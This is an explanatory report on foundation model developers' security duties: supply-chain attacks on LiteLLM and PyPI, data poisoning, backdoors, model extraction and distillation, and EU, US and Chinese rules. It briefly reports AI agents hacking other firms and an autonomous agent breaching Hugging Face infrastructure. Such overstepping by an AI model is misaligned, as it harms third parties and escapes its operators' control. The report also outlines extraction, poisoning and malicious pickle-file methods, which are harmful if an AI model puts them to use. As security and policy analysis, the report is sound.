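# Security obligations of foundation model developers: supply chain, training data records and protection against model extraction

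## What a model developer has to protect

Foundation model developers have duties, some legal and some voluntary, to protect the software they build on, their training data, the finished model and the abilities that customers pay for. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that the developer or its customers can adapt to many tasks. EU law uses the terms "general-purpose AI model" for the model and "provider" for its developer. Examples include GPT, Claude and Gemini. Customers of these models never hold a copy. Their software sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers through an application programming interface (API).

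A developer that sells access to a model has four kinds of asset to protect: code, training data, weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) and the model's abilities. The first three are files, which security engineers have decades of experience protecting. Protecting abilities is a less familiar problem, because every paying customer receives outputs that demonstrate them, and a customer who collects enough outputs can train another model on them.

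### From raw data to a public API

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses a coarser division that separates attacks during training from attacks on the deployed model. It also classifies attackers by whether they can control part of the training data, change the model's parameters, or only send the model queries.

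The first thing to protect is the code. Before training starts, the developer assembles a large stack of software, much of it open-source libraries maintained by strangers. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain. Someone who slips malicious code into a library can have it run on the developer's own machines, where it may also reach the data and the weights. AI development adds other dependencies, such as outside datasets and models trained by other organisations. A downloaded model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. Developers can track their dependencies with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, which for AI includes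 datasets and models as well as code.

Developers also have to protect their training data. In pre-training, the longest phase, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of material, for a language model mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of computing power. Developers scrape this material from a wide range of public sources, and no staff can read it all, so thousands of strangers control small parts of the training set. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves, for instance so that a chosen phrase switches off its refusals. The poisoned share of the data can be quite small. After pre-training, developers refine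 the model on example answers and on human ratings of its outputs. These datasets are far smaller, but they may draw on many outside contributors, any of whom could poison them too.

Poisoned data is hard to spot in a large collection, and ETSI assumes that developers will usually find it after training, if they find it at all. Its answer is a provenance record, which shows where data came from, when and how the developer obtained it, and what the developer then did to it. The recommended minimum is the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. The record does not prevent poisoning by itself, but a developer who hears that someone tampered with a website in March can use it to check whether the training set contains that site's pages and whether they were collected before or after the tampering.

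A cryptographic hash addresses the narrower problem of detecting changes to a file. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. If the publisher of a dataset posts its hash, anyone who downloads the dataset can compute the hash again and compare. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, since a domain may have changed hands after the publisher drew up the list. A match proves that the file is the one the publisher hashed, but the check can't detect poisoned data that was already in it.

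Training turns the code and data into weights, which are stored as a set of files. The biggest of Meta's original LLaMA models has about 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up some 130 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If someone with write access to the storage altered the weights, a hash would reveal the change. Copying them requires only read access and is harder to notice, because it leaves the original files intact.

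In deployment, the developer loads the weights onto servers and opens the API. Most outsiders now have only query access, which varies by API. Some APIs return probabilities along with the text, and some let customers fine-tune the model, which gives them some control over its parameters. The model's abilities are exposed from this point, because customers pay to use them. The weights remain exposed even after the developer retires the model, because they can still be run, so ETSI's final phase covers the disposal of data and models.

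### How a language model turns a prompt into text

One form of attack through the API depends on the arithmetic that produces each token. The model first splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through its many layers. The result, just before the last layer, is a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a large table of weights to give one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole calculation for a prompt *p* as

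softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*))

where *g*(*p*) is the hidden state, with *h* numbers in it, and **W** is the last layer's table, with *h* columns and one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

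Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and that after "The capital of France is" the model gave "Paris" a logit of 5, "a" a logit of 2 and "Lyon" a logit of 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which makes the probabilities 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The system picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token, thousands of times for a long answer.

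An attacker can exploit the fact that *h*, the size of the hidden state, is much smaller than *l*, the size of the vocabulary. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. In the smallest of them, 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently. Someone who collects complete lists of these scores, or logits, for many different prompts will find that, after the first 4,096 or so, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. That number is the width of the model, which the developer may never have published. With more algebra, the attacker can also recover the last layer from the same lists, apart from a transformation that they cannot determine.

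Production APIs do not normally return complete lists of logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of none that did. Some gave partial access, such as the probabilities of the few most likely tokens or an option to raise or lower chosen tokens' scores, and an attacker can reconstruct the full list from enough of this partial access.

Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, before its final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text. Because the trace shows how the model reached its answer, it is unusually good material for training somebody else's model, and developers usually hide the full version from users.

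### Stolen weights, recovered parameters and copied abilities

People often describe very different events as "stealing a model". The most complete loss is theft of the weights. A thief who copies the files, whether by breaking in or with an insider's help, can run the model on other hardware without usage limits, monitoring or an account that the developer could close. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals, or study its internals to design attacks, some of which will also work on other companies' models.

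Parameter extraction uses queries alone to recover some of a model's weights or its dimensions. So far it has recovered little from production language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable, but this result concerns the general problem and leaves room for partial success. Researchers have rebuilt some small neural networks almost exactly, and Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer and its width from production language models. In the smallest LLaMA model, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights, which is under 2% of the model's roughly seven billion. In the largest, the share is about 0.4%. An attacker can't run a model from its last layer, but the width can hint at the model's overall size, which a developer may want to keep secret.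 Carlini and colleagues worried more about what extensions of the attack might recover later.

Someone can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student gets none of the teacher's weights and may have a quite different design. Carlini and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish attackers who want fidelity, a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input, from those who want accuracy, a copy that performs as well on some set of tasks. Someone distilling a commercial model usually wants accuracy. For example, they may want a student that writes equally good code, even if no line of it matches what the teacher would have written.

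Distillation is also a standard and respectable technique. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) noted in Senate testimony, and academic researchers often distil commercial models too. Permission separates such uses from copying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, contrasts authorised distillation, within a company or under a permissive licence, with covert distillation by outsiders, which often breaches the developer's terms of use. Authorised developers may be able to train on the teacher model's internal calculations, while outsiders have only its outputs. The quality of the outsiders' student model depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have. In 2026 several American developers reported large distillation campaigns by outsiders,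 which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes as covert and industrial in scale.

A distilled copy is generally less valuable than stolen weights. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals but sell for less. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, because the copier selects the outputs the copy learns from, and filters that run on the developer's servers are not part of the model. However, the Forum offers no measurements to support the claim, and it speaks for companies with a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

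Sources define model extraction differently. Lawfare treats it as the same thing as a "distillation attack", whereas NIST's glossary reserves the term for attacks that reveal a model's architecture or parameters. The broader sense is more useful here and covers both parameter extraction and copying a model's abilities through queries. It does not cover breaking into a server, although the Washington Examiner wrote of foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about a case from the summer of 2026, states that the operators broke no encryption and compromised no database. They got the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, so stronger storage security would not have stopped them.

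### Which obligations bind

Security rules for model developers appear in documents that look alike but differ greatly in legal force. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether they agree to it or not, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. The EU's AI Act is the main example for foundation models.

A standard is a technical document that a standards body agrees on, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. ETSI's standard often uses "shall" for what a developer has to do to claim conformity, which can make the standard look compulsory. Standards organisations have until 30 September 2026 to endorse it at national level and withdraw conflicting national standards, but this deadline does not apply to AI companies. Much of the text comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), including, word for word,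 the requirement that developers release hashes of the model components they share. The Code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". NIST states in a footnote to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that the publication has no force of law and creates no legal standard or defence.

Some codes of practice fall between statute and voluntary standard. The statute sets a duty in general terms, and the code describes one way to fulfil it. Signing is optional, but a company that signs and follows the code can use it to show the regulator that it meets the duty. Other companies have to show this by other means. The AI Act gives its code of practice for general-purpose models this role.

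A government advisory creates no duty, but it may matter later if a customer or a court asks why a company ignored a published warning. In September 2026, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation campaigns. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* gives its purpose as "to raise awareness".

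A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. ETSI recommends that developers who hire an outside supplier make sure the supplier follows the standard, and a clause in the supply contract is the obvious way to do it. Contracts are also the developer's first protection against copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the copying of its models as a violation of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. But terms bind only those who accepted them, and copiers often buy access from a proxy service, a reseller that hides who is asking by passing customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The company that trains on the outputs may therefore never have agreed to the developer's terms.

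## Which laws, standards and codes apply, and to whom

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws that impose duties on foundation model developers. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer in San Francisco that sells API access to customers in Paris is therefore a provider under the Act, and Article 54 requires it to appoint a representative in the EU. Several American states have passed narrower laws aimed at the biggest developers. China has both a binding regulation and a formally voluntary standard. The UK code and the ETSI standard are not binding by themselves.

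### The AI Act's two levels of duty

The European Commission's text of *Article 53*, current as of July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires security measures.

Article 55 contains the security duty and applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the article does not define "adequate".

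The dividing line depends on how much computation went into training. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight per token. For the model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues used as an illustration, this gives

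6 × (5.2 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25,

which is over the line. Meta trained its original 65-billion-weight LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or some 5.5 × 10^23 operations, about one-eighteenth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

A developer has to do this calculation itself rather than wait for the Commission. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives a provider two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, starting when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Office before the model exists.

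According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date. Older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The same API may therefore offer an older model that doesn't yet have to comply alongside a newer one that does.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55.

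### What signing the Code of Practice brings

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Microsoft, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies may sign individual chapters, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they then cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance in the areas covered by the chapters they leave out.

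Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a European harmonised standard. Under the Act, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, the strongest protection available. The regulator then starts by assuming that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and confer no such presumption. A signatory does get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the regulator concentrates on whether it is keeping to the Code. The Commission also has to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

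The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that could have given the Code general validity throughout the EU and so made it compulsory. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

### How the AI Office enforces the Act

The AI Office had no power to enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *Article 101* of the AI Act also allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less, although any fine has to be proportionate.

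The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's explanatory page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Even so, it used those powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September.

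The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignores a request under the Act's information powers risks a fine. Article 101 makes no exception for simple requests. Under the Omnibus's parallel rules for AI systems, answering a simple request is voluntary, though a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after security incidents involving the companies' AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches, so the investigation may test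 its scope as well as the two companies' conduct.

Evaluations are the most intrusive of the Office's powers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, which starts on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to source code, weights and the servers that run the model, at any level of access that the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Before it fines a provider, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

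These evaluations create a security risk. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, but access logs are one way developers detect that someone is copying their model's weights. To address this risk, the regulation requires outside experts to commit to security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints them. The provider has to rely on that assessment because it may be unable to monitor the experts itself during the evaluation.

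### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so the 520-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall under Article 55 but not under SB 53. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They have to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

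California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires outside audits.

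The state penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is about $600 million, or 600 times what California can seek for one violation. However, a developer could commit many violations at once, and a public lawsuit by an attorney general may harm its reputation more than its finances.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and incorporate it into its procurement rules. Suppliers have to comply only when the requirements appear in their contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the department, directly or through a contractor, has no duties under the section.

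A bill now before the Senate would go further, but it binds nobody unless Congress passes it. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would exceed California's maximum penalty on the fifth day.

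### China's standard

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The standard is formally voluntary (the "T" in its number means "recommended"), but the government's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding. They require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The standard describes what such an assessment should cover, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has little practical choice but to follow it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, and a provider that breaks the Measures may have to suspend its service. A foreign developer that does not serve the Chinese public does not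 need to follow the standard.

### Why "shall" does not bind

The UK code of January 2025 covers any business, organisation or individual that creates or adapts an AI model, including an open-source one. It excludes academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory, and it is unlikely to cover vendors that sell models without developing or deploying them. No regulator enforces the code, and there is no penalty for breaching it. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard.

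ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, keeping the scope and vocabulary. ETSI defines "shall" in its drafting rules and bans "must" from its documents except in direct quotation. A "shall" is only a condition for claiming conformity, so a developer that makes no such claim can ignore the standard without breaking any rule. But once a statute or contract adopts the standard, ignoring a "shall" breaches that statute or contract.

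EN 304 223 is a European standard, but following it does not give a developer a presumption of conformity under Article 55 of the AI Act. That requires a *harmonised* standard, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request in order to apply EU legislation. EN 304 223 grew out of the British code, and its foreword mentions only the ETSI committee that produced it, not a Commission request. It lists the AI Act as an informative reference, a category ETSI describes as potentially useful but not necessary for conformity. A developer could still offer its conformity with the standard as evidence that its cybersecurity is adequate, which the Commission could accept or reject.

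### Reporting incidents

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's limit will be 72 hours. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

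The EU's reporting deadlines come from the Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a first report within two days if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. A company that has not signed can argue that a longer delay was not "undue", but the AI Office may well judge the delay by the Code's deadlines.

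The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. If an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a signatory to the Code has five days to report it, because the Code classes the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under SB 53, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report it to California.

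The UK code instead asks developers to create, test and maintain an incident management plan. Such a plan may limit damage in the first hours more than a reporting deadline would, but it gives outsiders no way to learn how often such incidents happen.

### Outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Until then, regulators in the three states will rely mostly on what developers publish and report about themselves.

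The AI Act does not require a yearly audit either, but the European Commission can send in its own evaluators when it chooses. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and any contract between them over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people, because many specialists in testing advanced models work under contract for the companies that make them.

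ETSI has a separate document, TS 104 216, with guidance on how to evaluate an AI system's conformity with EN 304 223. It is also only an informative reference, so the standard does not oblige developers to use it. A buyer could make a TS 104 216 assessment a condition of purchase, and a good result would give some assurance about the developer's security but would not show that the developer complies with the AI Act. The UK code recommends independent security testers, but it uses "should" instead of "shall", so they are not a condition of following the code.

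### A large and a small developer compared

Suppose two American companies each launch a model in 2026, keep the weights private and sell API access throughout the US and the EU. The large company has a turnover of €20 billion and trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The small one has a turnover of €8 million and used 10^24. The small company's model still counts as general-purpose, because the usual threshold in the Commission's guidelines is 10^23 operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video.

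| Instrument | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 54: representative in the EU | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 55: risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies | Does not apply unless the Commission designates the model |
| Maximum fine under Article 101 | €600 million | €15 million |
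| California SB 53 | Applies in full | Does not apply |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Applies | Does not apply |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Applies | Does not apply |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The small company's maximum fine is almost twice its annual turnover. For breaches of the Act's rules on AI *systems*, smaller companies face whichever of the two limits is lower, and the Omnibus extended this protection to somewhat bigger firms, called small mid-caps. Article 101, which governs models, contains no such rule, although the requirement of proportionality makes a ruinous fine unlikely.

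If the small company released its weights and the required technical information under a free and open-source licence, it would no longer need to prepare the documentation for regulators and downstream companies, but it would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. If it had fine-tuned another company's model instead of training its own, it would probably not count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model. Under the guidelines, a modification generally has to use more than a third of the original model's training computation to do so.

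The large company may face closer supervision if it also runs its own chatbot. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect business premises in the EU and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders.

The small company has to describe its model to regulators, but none of the AI laws in the table requires it to protect the weights. Data protection law still applies to any personal data it holds. Pressure to protect the weights is more likely to come from customers. If a bank's contract for API access requires conformity with EN 304 223, the company has to meet every applicable "shall" in the standard, and the bank can sue if it does not.

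## Securing third-party code, models and build systems

Attackers can reach a model developer's systems indirectly, through the outside code, models and datasets it uses or the contractors it hires.

### Malicious packages

Engineers write most AI software in Python and install packages of ready-made code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. Installing one package also installs the packages it depends on, often in their newest versions. An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can release a malicious new version, and many machines will run it before anyone reviews it. The malicious code typically searches for passwords and access keys, some of which let the attacker tamper with more packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this cycle continues as long as it yields more credentials.

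Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. This open-source package lets software call more than 100 language models through one interface. Machines that run it often hold keys to several paid AI services, which makes it a valuable target.

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply*, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system automatically downloaded and ran it. The malicious scanner sent the build system's credentials to the attackers, who used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

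PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI puts the exposure at two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700. LiteLLM then paused releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its release process from scratch, according to its release notes for *v1.83.0*.

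Attackers also target model developers' own packages. On 11 May 2026, they published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, along with more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. According to a later LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026), the malware ran as soon as a program imported the Mistral package.

### Hijacked build systems

A build system turns source code into a finished package and publishes it. An attacker who controls one can add malicious code after engineers have reviewed the source, and users will receive it through the official channel. This happened to LiteLLM in October.

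Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. Nobody had limited the token to the tasks the tool performed, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran build jobs that leaked more tokens, including those of two engineers.

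The attacker next had to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. They couldn't get approval for this change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

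The malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 21 October. Users could download it from PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes, and LiteLLM took almost another hour to remove the Docker images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run. The security firm Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

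LiteLLM responded by removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation and revoking its tokens for all internal systems and outside vendors. It had already tightened its release process after March, but acknowledged that this had not prevented the October attack.

### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can carry ordinary malware as well as a backdoor in its weights. Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, was for years the usual way to store models made with PyTorch, a widely used library for training them. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of these instructions call functions. A harmless file might call a function that creates an empty table to hold weights, while a malicious file might call one that runs an operating-system command to download a program.

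An attacker uploads a model file containing a malicious command to a public site, perhaps as an improved version of a popular model. When an engineer downloads the file and loads it to try the model, Python follows the file's instructions in order, so the malicious command runs before the model produces any output. The command runs with the engineer's access to data and servers. The model may then work normally, giving the engineer no reason to suspect anything.

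Developers can prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded by using a format that holds only data. A file in the safetensors format begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch also blocks most function calls by default when it loads a pickle file. Neither measure protects an engineer who agrees to run Python code supplied with the model, and a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model.

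Datasets can also run code. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models and datasets. The system reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

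### Contractors and data suppliers

An attacker can also attack one of the developer's suppliers, which may have weaker security than the developer. A breach there can expose whatever the developer has shared with the supplier. If the supplier has accounts on the developer's systems, the attacker can try to use them. If it provides training data, the attacker can tamper with that data.

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen material included customers' datasets and details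 of their secret projects. Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). All three customers were at risk even if they had not installed LiteLLM themselves, because Mercor had installed it.

### Controlling what enters a build

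The simplest defence against a malicious new release is not to install it automatically. Developers can pin a dependency, which means naming an exact version instead of accepting the newest. A lock file also records each package's cryptographic hash, so the installer rejects a file with different contents even if the version number matches. PyPI recommends lock files and notes that `pip freeze`, a common command for recording a project's packages, does not create one because it saves version numbers without hashes.

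In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image because the image did not pick up the new versions from PyPI. In October, the attacker also published malicious official images, so only users who stayed on an older version were safe. Developers also have to pin the tools that run during the build. LiteLLM's build system fetched the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner, which let the attackers in.

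The March attack gives a rough measure of how many users pin their dependencies to fixed versions. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI would expect about 260,000 installs in 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000, or about 46%, and PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of installs had taken the newest version. These figures cover only one package, and a single automated system can install it many times a day, so the share of companies that don't pin could be quite different.

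PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. It would have blocked all the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI removed or froze within hours. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In March the first of 13 user reports reached PyPI 79 minutes after the malicious upload. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so developers need a way to let urgent ones through.

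After an attack, a bill of materials helps a developer find which of its systems contain a bad version. In March, LiteLLM published scripts that search an organisation's build logs for the two malicious versions. A company with complete bills of materials could search those instead to find affected systems, including those where LiteLLM was a dependency of another package.

Two common software bill of materials formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can list a model as a component and attach a description of its training data, intended use and known limitations. SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields including how the data was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Both formats can record hashes, but they depend on what the developer enters. A list that covered only LiteLLM's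 finished package would have left out Trivy, which was part of the build system.

### Isolated builds and attestations

In March, the malicious scanner ran where it could read the credentials for publishing packages. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, LiteLLM now runs security scans and tests in isolated environments, keeps the release process in a separate repository, and publishes to PyPI with credentials that expire quickly. A malicious scanner there would have much less to steal, and an attacker who did steal a publishing credential would have to use it almost immediately.

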